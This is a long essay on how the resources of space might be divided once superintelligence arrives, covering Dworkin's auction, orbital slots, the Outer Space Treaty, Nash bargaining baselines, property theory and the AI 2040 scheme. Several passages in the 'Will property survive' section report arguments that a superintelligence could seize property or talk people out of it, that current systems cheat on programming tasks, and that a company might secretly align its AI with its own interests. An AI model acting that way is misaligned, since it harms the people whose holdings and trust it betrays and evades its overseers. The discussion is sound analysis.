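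The auction avoids this by offering things in whatever form the bidders ask for. It also measures the size of a share by what other people give up by not having it. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, from a philosophy course, explain that the winner of a lot must pay more than anyone else would. If many people want the beach, its owner will have few shells left for anything else.

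Heath (2004) argues in *Dworkin's auction* that Dworkin misunderstood how auctions work. In Heath's view, passing the envy test has no conceptual connection with holding an auction, and Dworkin's results need conditions much more ideal than he realized. Heath seems right about the envy test, since A and B's equal split passed it without any auction, and so did Plan P, which a market would reach only from unequal incomes. The case for the auction therefore has to rest on equal tokens and on prices that reflect other people's wishes.

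### Are health and talent resources?

Some of the castaways are blind or ill, and an equal number of shells doesn't make up for that. Dworkin counted health and talent as resources, but he didn't put them up for auction. If people could bid for one another's labor, a gifted surgeon would have to spend most of her shells buying back her own time.

He proposed imaginary insurance instead. We ask how much coverage people would buy if they all had the same wealth and knew how common a misfortune was, but not whether it would happen to them. Suppose one person in a society of a hundred is blind, and people would typically buy 30 shells of coverage against blindness. The fair premium is 30/100 = 0.3 shells, so the society collects that amount from each of the hundred people and gives the blind person 30.

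Michael Otsuka objects that the blind person may still envy everyone who can see, in which case people do not yet have equal resources, however fair the insurance was. Dworkin replied that equality requires people to face the same risks, not to end up equally well off. Williams and Otsuka discuss a case that seems especially relevant to a world with superintelligence, in which a medical breakthrough makes it cheap to insure against a terrible illness that used to be almost untreatable. Otsuka thinks the breakthrough brings society closer to equality of resources. According to Dworkin, society was already equal if everyone could buy the old insurance on the same terms, and it stays equal if everyone can buy the new kind.

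Williams defends Dworkin by separating two questions: what people should do about misfortunes they can affect, and whether the world would be more just with fewer misfortunes, even ones that nobody could have prevented. He thinks Dworkin's subject is the first. This distinction makes Dworkin's position consistent, but anyone designing a division scheme still has to decide whether people with damaged bodies are entitled to a larger share of the stars.

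### Rules that come before the auction

An auction can settle much of the list, including whether to sell whole star systems or single planets and how many tonnes of iron equal one tonne of hydrogen. But people must still decide who may bid and whether the things for sale include the Earth and copies of people's minds. Dworkin added in a 1987 essay that an auction needs a system of liberties and constraints in place first, because people can't know what to bid until they know what they may do with what they win.

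In a hypothetical auction, Ann and Ben have 100 tokens each and both want a planet covered in jungle. Ann would pay up to 30 tokens for it and keep the jungle. Ben would pay 80 if he could dismantle the planet for materials, but only 10 if he had to leave it as it is. If the rules allow dismantling, Ben wins by bidding just over 30. If they forbid it, Ann wins by bidding just over 10 and has almost 90 tokens left. Although Ann and Ben start with equal tokens, the rule on dismantling decides who gets the planet and how much else each of them can buy.

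The auctioneer could sell the right to dismantle the planet as a separate lot. Ben would pay up to 70 for it, the difference between his two valuations, and Ann's 30 wouldn't be enough to stop him. But offering the right for sale already overrules anyone who thinks that nobody should destroy a living planet at any price. Other rules can't be sold as lots. People won't pay for a planet that anybody may seize by force, so a rule against seizing it has to exist before the bidding starts.

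By default, Dworkin would let people use their resources as they like, within the limits needed to keep people and their property safe. He thought needless restrictions would distort prices, since people who want something for a forbidden purpose would bid too little for it. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, he regarded liberty as a condition of equality, so the two could not really conflict.

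The default is reasonable for most uses of land or clay, but it favors Ben in the dispute over the jungle. People will also disagree about what safety requires, especially if one holder's experiment could damage a neighboring star system. Prices depend on the enforcement rules, so people have to settle at least some of those rules before they can measure resources.

### The geostationary orbit

Countries have already argued about these questions over the geostationary orbit, a ring about 35,800 kilometers above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it appears fixed in the sky, which makes it useful for broadcasting. The ring is about 265,000 kilometers long, but satellites using the same radio frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close. At a typical spacing of two degrees, or almost 1,500 kilometers, there is room for 180 satellites sharing the same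 frequencies. The scarce resource is a position together with a set of frequencies, and better antennas can create more of it.

In 1976, eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, signed the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory as their own natural resource. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and therefore isn't part of outer space. Other countries rejected the claim, and one difficulty with the argument is that the gravity comes from the whole planet.

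Positions in geostationary orbit mostly went to whichever country registered a satellite first with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Poorer countries feared that nothing good would be left by the time they could afford satellites. In 1988 the ITU adopted a plan that reserved at least one position for every member country in certain frequency bands, while first come, first served continued in others. Because the guarantee was the same for every country, Tonga, with about 100,000 people, was guaranteed far more per person than India.

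Tonga also used the older rule. In the late 1980s it filed for 16 positions over the Pacific, far more than it needed, intending to rent them out. Intelsat, the international consortium that then ran most satellites linking countries, protested that this was speculation. Tonga ended up with six positions and offered to lease them for about $2 million a year each. It had turned a right to register satellites into a tradable asset, although the ITU's rules were meant to prevent interference and the ITU had never put the positions up for sale.

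Some writers would use the ITU as a model for mining in space. In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier discusses James Schwartz's proposal to give states mining rights in this way, but leans toward the kind of regulation used for deep-sea mining.

### The Outer Space Treaty and extracted materials

The Bogotá claim conflicted with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, "or by any other means". Article I requires that the exploration and use of space benefit all countries.

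Whether someone may own what they dig up in space is disputed. The United States passed a law in 2015 giving its companies rights to resources they extract there, and the United Arab Emirates and Luxembourg have similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for activity in space led by the United States, hold that extraction is not in itself appropriation. Supporters often compare extraction to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. But an analysis from the Stimson Center argues that extraction implies ownership or a license, and that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation "by means of use" is unambiguous. It adds that no clear law decides between two countries that want to mine the same part of an asteroid.

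Fish reproduce, which weakens the comparison between fishing and mining. A company that removes all the ice from a lunar crater has taken most of the crater's value. Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023), in *One Small Step*, point out that existing agreements do little to handle conflicts between scientific research and mining, particularly over this ice. Location matters too. O'Brien, in *Governance Without A New Government*, names the "peaks of eternal sunlight", high ground on the Moon where the Sun almost never sets, among the scarce resources countries may fight over. A mining company could occupy such a peak for decades without formally owning it.

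If people may own extracted material but not the place it came from, resources go to whoever arrives first with the right machines. An early start is then the most valuable resource, and an equal division of the stars would have no legal basis. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead called for an international system to govern the use of lunar resources, but *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* on space law note that no major spacefaring country has ratified it. The think tank Common Wealth also wants to keep space in common ownership. Its *Star Wars* (2025) argues that the 1967 treaty already protects space as a commons, and that companies and wealthy countries are trying to undo this. Anyone who accepts that argument would object to treating the galaxies as things that individuals may own, which is the first step of a division scheme.

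## From what starting point are the shares reckoned?

Suppose Ann owns a house, Ben rents a room, and an AI gives each of them 50 star systems. If Ann keeps her house, both gain 50 systems. If her house first goes into the common stock, she gains 50 systems but loses the house. We need a baseline to say how much a division gives someone. Even an equal split has a baseline, because it treats everything in the stock as belonging to nobody until it is divided.

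The baseline also includes what each party gets if the talks fail. This usually matters more, since someone who would do well without an agreement can hold out for a larger share. Writers on the subject mostly have one of these baselines in mind:

- No ownership: nobody has a claim to anything until the parties agree.
- Present property: people keep what they legally own now, including company shares and whatever those shares turn into.
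- Seizure: each party gets what it could take and hold by force.
- No superintelligence: each party gets what it would have had if nobody had built the AI.

### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that shows how much depends on this choice. Two parties are to divide something. Their utilities from a division are u₁ and u₂, and their disagreement payoffs, the utilities they get if they reach no agreement, are d₁ and d₂. Among the divisions that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff, Nash's rule picks the one that makes

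(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible. He proved that no other rule meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, it treats the parties alike when their positions are alike, it doesn't depend on the units in which each party's utility comes, and it keeps to its choice if some of the divisions it passed over become impossible.

The condition about units removes the problem that ruled out the weighted sum. Doubling all of Ann's numbers doubles the product for every division, so the same division still has the largest product, and nobody has to put Ann's and Ben's numbers on a common scale.

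Let them divide 100 units of resources, with each valuing every unit equally. If Ann receives x, the rule maximizes

(x − d₁)(100 − x − d₂)

The two factors always add up to 100 − d₁ − d₂, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left over:

x = d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2

Here is the result for four pairs of invented disagreement payoffs, with Ann as the richer and better armed of the two.

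| Baseline | Disagreement payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Ann receives | Ben receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ownership | 0, 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Present property | 30, 5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Seizure | 60, 10 | 75 | 25 |
| No superintelligence | 3, 1 | 51 | 49 |

The seizure payoffs add up to only 70 because a fight would destroy the other 30 units. Without superintelligence, both payoffs are tiny because neither party could reach most of the resources. The rule and Ann's and Ben's tastes are the same in every row, so changing the baseline is enough to move a quarter of all the resources from one of them to the other.

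Under this rule, you can raise your share by hurting the other party's prospects as well as by improving your own. Suppose Ann can build a weapon that would leave Ben with nothing after a fight. Building it lowers her disagreement payoff from 60 to 56 and his from 10 to 0, so her share rises from 75 to 78 without her ever firing it. If people expect the division to start from what each could seize, they have a reason to arm beforehand.

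They also have to agree on how a fight would turn out. If Ann expects to seize 60 units and Ben, overestimating his strength, expects to seize 45, they want at least 105 between them. No division of 100 satisfies both, so they may fight even though fighting destroys 30 units. Political scientists count such mistakes among the main explanations for war.

Assuming that both parties value every unit equally is convenient, but it affects the shares. Suppose Ann still values every unit equally, but Ben's utility is the square root of the units he receives, so he would accept 25 units for certain as gladly as an even chance of getting all 100. With disagreement payoffs of 0 and 0, Nash's rule gives Ben 33.3 units and Ann 66.7. Most people would probably resemble Ben if they were dividing a galaxy, so a party with limitless ambitions would get a larger share than they would, even from a baseline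 that treats everyone alike.

### Locke's proviso

Starting from a world without owners is less neutral than it sounds, because people must still choose whether anyone may take what they find or nobody may take anything unless everyone agrees. In the seventeenth century, John Locke started from common land and argued that a person could come to own part of it by working it, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others.

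Read strictly, this condition (Locke's proviso) forbids nearly all ownership. Suppose Zoe finds no land left to take. Yusuf, who took the last plot, did not leave her enough, so he shouldn't have taken it. But then whoever took the plot before his left Yusuf nothing he could rightfully take, so that person was at fault too. The same reasoning applies to everyone who took land earlier, back to the first person who fenced any.

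Robert Nozick, who sets out this regress in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), escapes it by weakening the proviso. On his version, you may take an unowned thing if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Someone who loses only the chance to take it doesn't count as worse off. Nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge what they like for the water. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common materials may refuse to sell it, because without her the sick would have had no drug.

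This proviso forbids very little in space. People depend on sunlight, so nobody may enclose the Sun. But nobody uses the distant galaxies, so if Ann's probes reached all of them first, Ben would be no worse off than he is today. He would lose only the chance to get there himself, which Nozick doesn't count as making him worse off.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership with only one alternative, leaving the land open to everyone. Suppose Ann and Ben each gather 10 baskets of food a year from an open field. Ann fences it, organizes the work, harvests 40 baskets and pays Ben 11. Ben has more than his original 10, so Nozick's proviso is satisfied. But if Ben had fenced the field first, he might have organized the work equally well and kept 29 baskets, and if they had owned it jointly, they might have agreed on 20 each. Defenders of private property reply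 that it makes land more productive, so latecomers gain as well. Higher productivity explains why Ben gets 11 baskets instead of 10, but it doesn't justify giving Ann the other 29.

### Hale on property and bargaining power

The law professor Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that letting present property stand is an intervention like any other, even if it looks like leaving things alone. He was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property only stops people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that the government also stops people from using someone else's property peacefully.

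Hale considered the options of a man with no money. The man has to eat. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids him to eat any particular food without its owner's permission. He could grow his own food or make things to sell, but the fields and machines all have owners too. So he works for one of these owners, on terms the owner will accept. He has some power of his own because he can refuse to work, and this is why his wage is higher than the bare cost of feeding him. Hale concluded that everyone's income depends on how strongly they can press others and how well they can resist pressure.

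In Nash's terms, property law sets the disagreement payoffs. Suppose an owner and a worker can produce 100 units together. If they fail to agree, the owner lives on 40 units from her stores and the worker has nothing, so Nash's rule gives her 70 and him 30. If the law had given the worker a garden that yields 20 units, the split would be 60 and 40 for the same work.

Now suppose that machines can produce the 100 units without the worker. The owner's disagreement payoff is then 100, so there is no gain left to share, and a worker without a garden gets nothing. A superintelligence that could do every job would put most people in this position. If shares were reckoned from present property, they would have little to bargain with except what they already own.

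Libertarians usually reply that coercion means violating someone's rights, so an owner who keeps others off her land coerces nobody. This doesn't help in choosing a baseline, because it assumes the land is rightfully hers, which the parties have yet to settle.

Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher sympathetic to free markets, tries a different reply in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026). He accepts that property restricts what others can do and that the state backs the restriction with force, but argues that the same is true of everyone's right to their own body. If excluding people from a factory is coercion, then a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. We can't use a concept that covers every arrangement to identify the bad ones. Zwolinski would judge coercion by degree. A company town with one employer is worrying, but a competitive labor market with a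 decent safety net usually isn't.

The kidney example works against people who quote Hale to condemn markets, but Hale warned that calling an act coercive doesn't condemn it. The example doesn't refute his narrower claim that the law decides what each party can fall back on, and that a different law would produce different bargains. Zwolinski's test may even count against using present property as a baseline for dividing the stars. If a handful of owners held all productive property, other people would have about as few alternatives as the residents of a company town.

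### If war is no longer the last resort

Countries today bargain knowing that either side could go to war. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post, proposes removing that option with a superintelligence whose job is to keep the peace. The superintelligence would prevent invasions but would not decide how to divide the universe. The post's author hopes people can leave that decision until they are wiser and have better advisers.

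A reader commented that the question can't be put off so easily. If war is banned, negotiations will depend on some new fallback for when they fail, and somebody has to choose it when setting up the AI. The reader thought that present property rights, without war, might work as the fallback on Earth. A fallback is much harder to find for things that nobody owns yet, such as the resources of space. The major powers might also reject any fallback that leaves them worse off than they expect to be without the AI.

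The earlier numbers show why. Suppose the 100 units are unclaimed star systems, and Ann and Ben speak for rival countries. If the countries race for the stars, Ann's expects 60 and Ben's expects 10. Now suppose a treaty forbids war and claims to space until everyone agrees on a division. Both disagreement payoffs fall to 0, so Nash's rule gives each country 50. Ann's country would do better by racing, so it won't sign unless the treaty promises it at least 60 systems, but a treaty that promises this has already divided most of the stars. The reader expected that large enough gains from trade would make some compromise possible, but saw a risk that the parties would have to decide the hard questions up front.

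A country strong enough to do well in a race can therefore veto any baseline that ignores its strength. The night-watchman post partly accommodates this. It suggests that where the AI's rules are ambiguous, the AI should do what a fair bargain between the world powers would require, in proportion to their power, though the post says this needs a better specification. The seizure baseline would then still affect how resources are divided in peacetime.

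Under the post's proposal, the AI would also prevent extortion. The United States, for instance, could not threaten to publish many drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. Banning such threats would remove the incentive that led Ann to build her weapon. But another reader objected that most negotiating tactics use some leverage, so somebody would have to decide which threats are extortion and which are ordinary bargaining.

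### The treaty of 1700

A country might try to buy the stars early, while they are cheap. The night-watchman post imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave each of the other major powers part of Canada in return for the Milky Way outside the Earth. The post argues that we should regard such a treaty as illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 couldn't speak for everyone alive now or in the future and had no idea how much they were giving away. For the same reasons, if Singapore now offered money or natural resources for a large part of the reachable universe and launched probes to settle it, the night-watchman AI should stop the probes.

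One reader found this precaution unnecessary because everyone would ignore such a treaty by now. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the newly reached lands outside Europe between themselves. They renegotiated it often, and the rest of the world took almost no notice. History supports the reader when humans do the enforcing. But Tordesillas faded because Spain and Portugal couldn't keep other countries out. A superintelligence ordered to uphold an old claim might be able to keep others out, and the claim's owner might need that help. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay from the research group Forethought, discusses putting an enforcing AI aboard every ship that leaves for another star.

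The objections to the treaty of 1700 also apply to a treaty signed in 2030. Its signatories couldn't speak for people born later, and they would know only a little more than people in 1700 about what a galaxy is good for. The post's author wants to open parts of space to claims gradually but hasn't worked out when. Until then, the baseline is that nobody owns space, and the countries best placed to launch probes would have to accept that.

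### Will property survive at all?

A baseline of present property also assumes that property rights will still be respected. *On owning galaxies* argues that they probably won't. Property has always depended on someone's power to defend it, and a superintelligence would have more power than any owner or state. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. Even an AI that respected contracts could talk people into signing everything away. Several AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property, as countries do, without respecting humans' property. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. Yudkowsky also argues that human property law would not protect anyone against a superintelligence.

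One of the writers whom the post criticized replied that the survival of property is one possible outcome among many. If the AI is misaligned, humans get nothing and the question no longer arises. If its makers align it with the moral good, it might well redistribute everything, but he thought this very hard to do and saw no company attempting it. Companies train their systems to follow a written specification, under which the AI serves its users, obeys the law and, in some cases, defers to a corporate board. If that method keeps working, he argued, policymakers would ask their AIs for advice, the current order would change gradually, and money could keep its value. The people in charge would mostly be rich and would have little time to design a different system.

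His critics doubted that the method would keep working and that the specification would stay the same. One critic said that current systems cheat on programming tasks, which shows they haven't really absorbed their rules. A chief executive might also appoint loyal people, as Stalin did, and then change the specification to serve himself. The writer answered that an alignment team, a company and a government would all have to stay silent, and that the company's staff had a record of quitting and founding competitors. Someone then asked whether a whole company might quietly align its AI with its own interests against everyone else's. This objection seems stronger, because the staff would have less reason to resist.

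Another argument is that people have some bargaining power even against an AI willing to rob them, because it can't steal goods they haven't made yet. If they threaten to produce only enough to live on, a patient AI gains more by paying them in advance than by robbing them. But the threat works only while people produce something the AI wants and can't easily get elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can do every job itself.

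Doubt about whether property rights will survive should make owners more willing to share. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is an even chance that existing titles will become worthless if they fail to agree. Their expected disagreement payoffs fall from 30 and 5 to 15 and 2.5, and Ann's share under Nash's rule falls from 62.5 to about 56. The doubt would have the opposite effect if Ann expected to control the AI herself.

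### A bargain among the powerful

Someone is likely to hold that control, and some people in these debates expect the division to follow from it. In one forum discussion about whose values should guide a superintelligence, a participant thought that giving every human equal weight was too implausible to discuss as a practical matter. The participant thought it far more likely that a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, would negotiate an ad hoc distribution.

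Another participant favored equal weight because it was easy to agree on. It is a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out. If the parties haggle over more complicated shares, each may decide to race for the AI instead, and they could all lose everything. The parties would also want to inspect the AI's instructions, and simple instructions are easier to check. Since many countries already give each citizen one vote, equal weight would be a fairly small step further.

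The answer to this was that governments had shared power with their citizens because free and educated workers made countries rich. That reason disappears once machines do the work, just as Hale's worker loses his share when the owner no longer needs him.

The argument for equal weight is most convincing when the powerful parties don't know who would win a race and believe that racing could destroy them all. Their disagreement payoffs are then low and roughly equal, so Nash's rule splits the resources about evenly between them. But the split is even only among the parties that bargain. If two governments split the stars in half, each citizen gets whatever their government chooses to pass on.

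### Compensation and continuity

People outside the talks may still have a claim, because the builders of a superintelligence put them in danger too. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She too runs the risk that the project kills everyone, so fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits if it goes well.

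The minimum a person is owed is very low if we set it, as seems natural, by comparing her situation with a world without superintelligence. Suppose she would have had 1 unit of resources in that world, and the project to build the AI has a 10 percent chance of killing her. If we count death as 0 units, she breaks even on average if she gets 1/0.9, or about 1.1 units, when she survives. Many people would refuse that offer because they value their lives more than the figure implies. Nobody can be very confident about what she would have had, either. Without the AI, she might have died of an illness at forty, or lived to see some other invention make everyone rich.

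Bostrom and colleagues also see a reason to respect existing entitlements. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight that people with different views already give to various goals, without arguing for any particular theory of justice. They worry about concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, and about permutation, in which people's future wealth depends less on their present wealth. AI could increase both. Machines that replace workers would shift income from wages to capital, and income from capital is more unequal. The first developer might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a few lucky investments might completely change who is rich and who is poor.

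Anyone who dislikes such changes or expects to lose from them therefore has a reason to want continuity. The poor may have the opposite interest, since random reshuffling would benefit them on average. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who favor the poor for unselfish reasons usually want to narrow the gap between rich and poor, not to have a few of the poor trade places with the rich.

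Continuity in this sense doesn't require using present property as the baseline for dividing the stars. Suppose Ann has 3 units now and Ben has 1, and 96 new units become available. If they keep what they have and split the new units evenly, they end up with 51 and 49, the same as under Nash's rule with those payoffs. Ann still has 2 units more than Ben, so their ranking is unchanged, and wealth is less concentrated than before. If they instead divide the new units in proportion to present wealth, they end up with 75 and 25. Their ranking is again unchanged, and wealth is exactly as concentrated as before. Both divisions give Ben some of the benefit, so two people who accept everything Bostrom and colleagues ask for could still disagree about who gets 24 of the 100 units.

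## Who is counted, and by what rule are shares set and traded?

Once people have a baseline, they still need a division rule. In this example, ten people have 100 galaxies to divide. Rosa owns 55 percent of all existing wealth, and each of the other nine owns 5 percent.

| Division rule | Rosa gets | Each of the other nine gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal per head | 10 | 10 |
| By wealth | 55 | 5 |
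| By bargaining power | 44.2 | 6.2 |
| By lottery, one winner | 100 or nothing | 100 or nothing |
| Partly by merit | 9 | 14 for two of them, 9 for the rest |

The bargaining row uses Nash's rule. It assumes that in a fight Rosa could seize 40 galaxies and the others 2 each, and that the fight would destroy the remaining 42. The merit row sets aside 10 galaxies for people who have behaved well and assumes there are two such people.

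Few people openly defend dividing the stars by wealth. The rule usually enters through a proposal to hold an auction. If everyone bids with the same number of tokens, as on Dworkin's island, the auction carries out an equal division. If they bid with the money they already have, Rosa can buy 55 galaxies. Wealth at the time of the auction would also depend heavily on who had invested in AI. One forum writer turned down an early chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic, then valued at $1 billion, to avoid encouraging a race they thought dangerous. By 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The writer found it hard to accept that founders and early investors should own more of the universe as a result.

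A lottery gives everybody the same chance, but most people would probably dislike it. If someone's utility is the square root of the galaxies they own, a one-in-ten chance of 100 galaxies is worth the same to them as one guaranteed galaxy. Someone whose only project needs 60 galaxies would rather have the lottery ticket than an equal share of 10 galaxies, which would be useless to her. Trade brings the results of a lottery and an equal division closer together, because cautious people can agree before the draw to pool their winnings, and someone with a large project can gamble her equal share.

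Rewarding merit requires a judge and a measure of good conduct, and people who know the measure will try to score well on it. A judge could avoid this by counting only what people did before anyone announced the reward. The reward would then not encourage anyone to behave better, though people might still deserve it.

### Who would choose the rule?

In a vote between the first two rules, equal division beats division by wealth by nine votes to one. But if voters can propose any division, they can overturn any result by taking everything from one holder and splitting it among the other nine, who all gain. Starting from 10 galaxies each, the first such proposal leaves one person with nothing and the others with 11.1 each, and the next can do the same to one of those nine. To prevent this, somebody has to decide before the vote to allow only rules that don't single people out.

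In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi suggested a different test, in which you choose the rule you would want if you had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. To someone with square-root tastes, the wealth rule would be worth as much as 7.6 galaxies for certain, the bargaining rule 8.4, the merit rule 9.9 and equal division 10. But someone who values every galaxy equally would be indifferent among all five rules, since each gives people 10 galaxies on average. Harsanyi's test therefore supports equal shares only if people value each additional galaxy less than the last.

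Governments might choose before anyone can vote or reflect. *Carving Up the Future*, a forum essay, notes that Spain and Portugal negotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and only the accounts of a single voyage to go on. It suggests that people may have to make some decisions about the cosmos just as fast when AI takes off.

Governments might also give the shares to countries instead of people. If six of the ten people live under one dictator and each country gets 10 galaxies per inhabitant, the dictator controls 60. Some forum writers fear that a deal between the United States and China would similarly give an autocracy permanent power over a large part of space. A country that is democratic when it receives its share might also not stay democratic. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once their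 economies and armies no longer need people.

### Copies of people

Equal division gives no answer until there is a list of claimants. Suppose minds can run on computers, and Carl, one of the nine poorer people, makes ten copies of himself before the division. If the copies count as claimants, there are 20 claims, each worth 5 galaxies. Carl and his copies hold 11 of them, or 55 galaxies, which is as much as Rosa would have under the wealth rule. Each of the other nine people, including Rosa, gets 5. If the claimants vote on the division rule, Carl and his copies can also decide the result, with 11 of the 20 votes.

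With n people at the start, someone who makes c copies gets this share of the galaxies for their line:

(c + 1)/(n + c)

In a world of 8 billion people, one person would need about 8 billion copies to claim half the universe. If all ten people in the example make ten copies each, there are 110 claims. Each person and their copies together get 10 galaxies again, but each individual has less than one, and everyone has used resources to make the copies.

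A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* raised this problem, and its author suggested treating all of a person's clones as one entity. Carl and his copies would then share 10 galaxies. This removes the reward for copying but becomes harder to defend over time. After a century apart, the copies might disagree with Carl about everything, yet each would get only an eleventh of a stranger's share.

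The reader also worried about people who reproduce very fast and raise their children to share their aims, perhaps in secret. The author answered that forcing aims on children would be a serious human rights concern and might break the common rules. But forced loyalty would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary upbringing, since most parents hope to pass on some of their values.

A cutoff date would be simpler, as in the early proposal to divide everything once among the people alive now. The date would have to be a surprise or already past, since people would otherwise rush to make copies before it. Each new claimant's share could instead come from whoever created them. Nobody would then gain by making copies, but a child whose parent had given away all their galaxies would start with none, so shares might not stay equal beyond the first generation.

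### Future people and AI systems

Reserving equal shares for everyone who will ever live is harder still, because the number of future people depends on how resources are divided. One holder may fill a galaxy with people, while another may leave one empty. Calculating equal shares requires predicting these choices, but the size of the shares affects what holders choose. A fixed reserve for later generations avoids this circularity, but people alive now would have to decide its size.

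AI systems raise the problem of copies in an extreme form because a company can start another copy of a program in seconds. If all claimants get equal shares and every running copy counts as a claimant, 8 billion copies would be entitled to half the universe alongside 8 billion people. If each trained model counts only once, a few dozen models would get almost nothing.

Some people want to give AI systems resources for a different reason, in exchange for cooperation. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* includes deals that reward misaligned AIs, those with goals their makers didn't intend, for cooperating. A reader asked why aligned AIs should get nothing. Another reader replied that an aligned AI wants what people want, so rewarding it would mostly mean people doing what they already planned to do. A project member said they would want to reward aligned AIs too, but that how to do so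 needed more research. A reward of this kind depends on what the AI can offer or threaten, so it is division by bargaining power. An AI that is a claimant in its own right would be owed a share even if it had nothing to offer.

### The scheme in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to jointly control AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plans for dividing space are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this material out of the main scenario because they feared that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

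This account of the scheme comes mainly from critics. Everyone receives claims to space resources, which readers of the scenario call tickets. One reader estimated that each person would get, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. People can sell their claims for assets on Earth. According to *Contra AI 2040*, the supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. The scheme also sets aside 10 percent of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, and the supplement considers releasing resources in stages. Holders must obey common rules, including bans on slavery and torture.

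In the scenario, delegates advised by superintelligent AIs negotiate a "cosmic treaty". A reader asked why the delegates didn't have the AIs work out all of moral philosophy before negotiating. A member of the project agreed that relying on the AIs was basically the right approach if they were good enough at philosophy. The team had wanted to show concretely what a solution might look like. But he conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. If the AIs aren't good enough, the rule for dividing resources will come from the delegates, and so from whichever governments sent them.

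Another reader of *AI 2040* doubted that everybody should get an equal share, arguing that billions of people are religious fundamentalists or other fanatics. The reader thought that even with rules against slavery and torture, these people's parts of the universe would be much less valuable than they could have been. A defender of the scheme answered that the obvious alternative was an all-out fight over whose beliefs would rule the future. The defender said that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to tolerate each other turned out better than most other deals. They also expected dogmatic settlers to change their minds within a few thousand years. A third participant was less sure of this, since believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful.

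The defender's case doesn't depend on the settlers changing their minds. If people can be disqualified for holding the wrong beliefs, they will fight over who decides which beliefs are wrong, and a division scheme is meant to avoid that sort of collective choice.

### Would people sell their galaxies?

If each of the other nine people sold half of their 10 galaxies to Rosa, she would have 55 and they would have 5 each. The wealth rule gives the same division, except that here the nine would have received something on Earth in exchange. An equal division that allows sales can therefore end up resembling a division by wealth.

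The reader who estimated the size of the tickets doubted that it would go this far, because giving everyone two galaxies would flood the market with capital, and there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. The scenario's citizen's dividend supports this. Everyone receives it, and Alexander says it rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The highest price in the forum estimate based on today's wealth is $25,000 per galaxy. At that price, the 2035 dividend would buy 64 galaxies, so nobody would need to sell one to pay the rent.

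But buyers can offer land on Earth as well as money. The number of houses by the sea stays about the same however rich people become. Someone who plans to stay on Earth might happily trade two galaxies they will never see for one of those houses. A buyer with large ambitions in space and a lot of land on Earth could collect many galaxies this way.

### The objection to permanent inequality

*Contra AI 2040* accepts the rest of the scenario as far better than what its author expects to happen, but objects to the permanent inequality in the epilogue. It argues that people with fewer galaxies would die sooner, and that their being rich by today's standards is little comfort. Poor people in rich countries rarely die of famine or plague now, but they still die for lack of medicine or a home.

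Its other arguments are about the present. If people expect whatever they own when advanced AI arrives to determine their position forever, they have a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their payday. The supplement similarly argues that if people expect a division based on bargaining power, they will spend the crucial years competing for it instead of cooperating. *Contra AI 2040* argues that a scheme in which present wealth can buy galaxies has the same effect. The author doubts that the altruists' 10 percent would help, since people facing permanent inequality will want to accumulate wealth, and any test of altruism would be easy to game. Another worry is political. As people repeat the claim that a permanent underclass is acceptable if everyone in it is rich, they are likely to drop the condition.

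The post's first remedy is to make shares inalienable, which means that holders can't transfer them. Holders couldn't sell their shares, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The law already bars people from selling their organs or selling themselves into slavery, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The post acknowledges that a ban would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, but argues that this is justified when people would be selling their own future.

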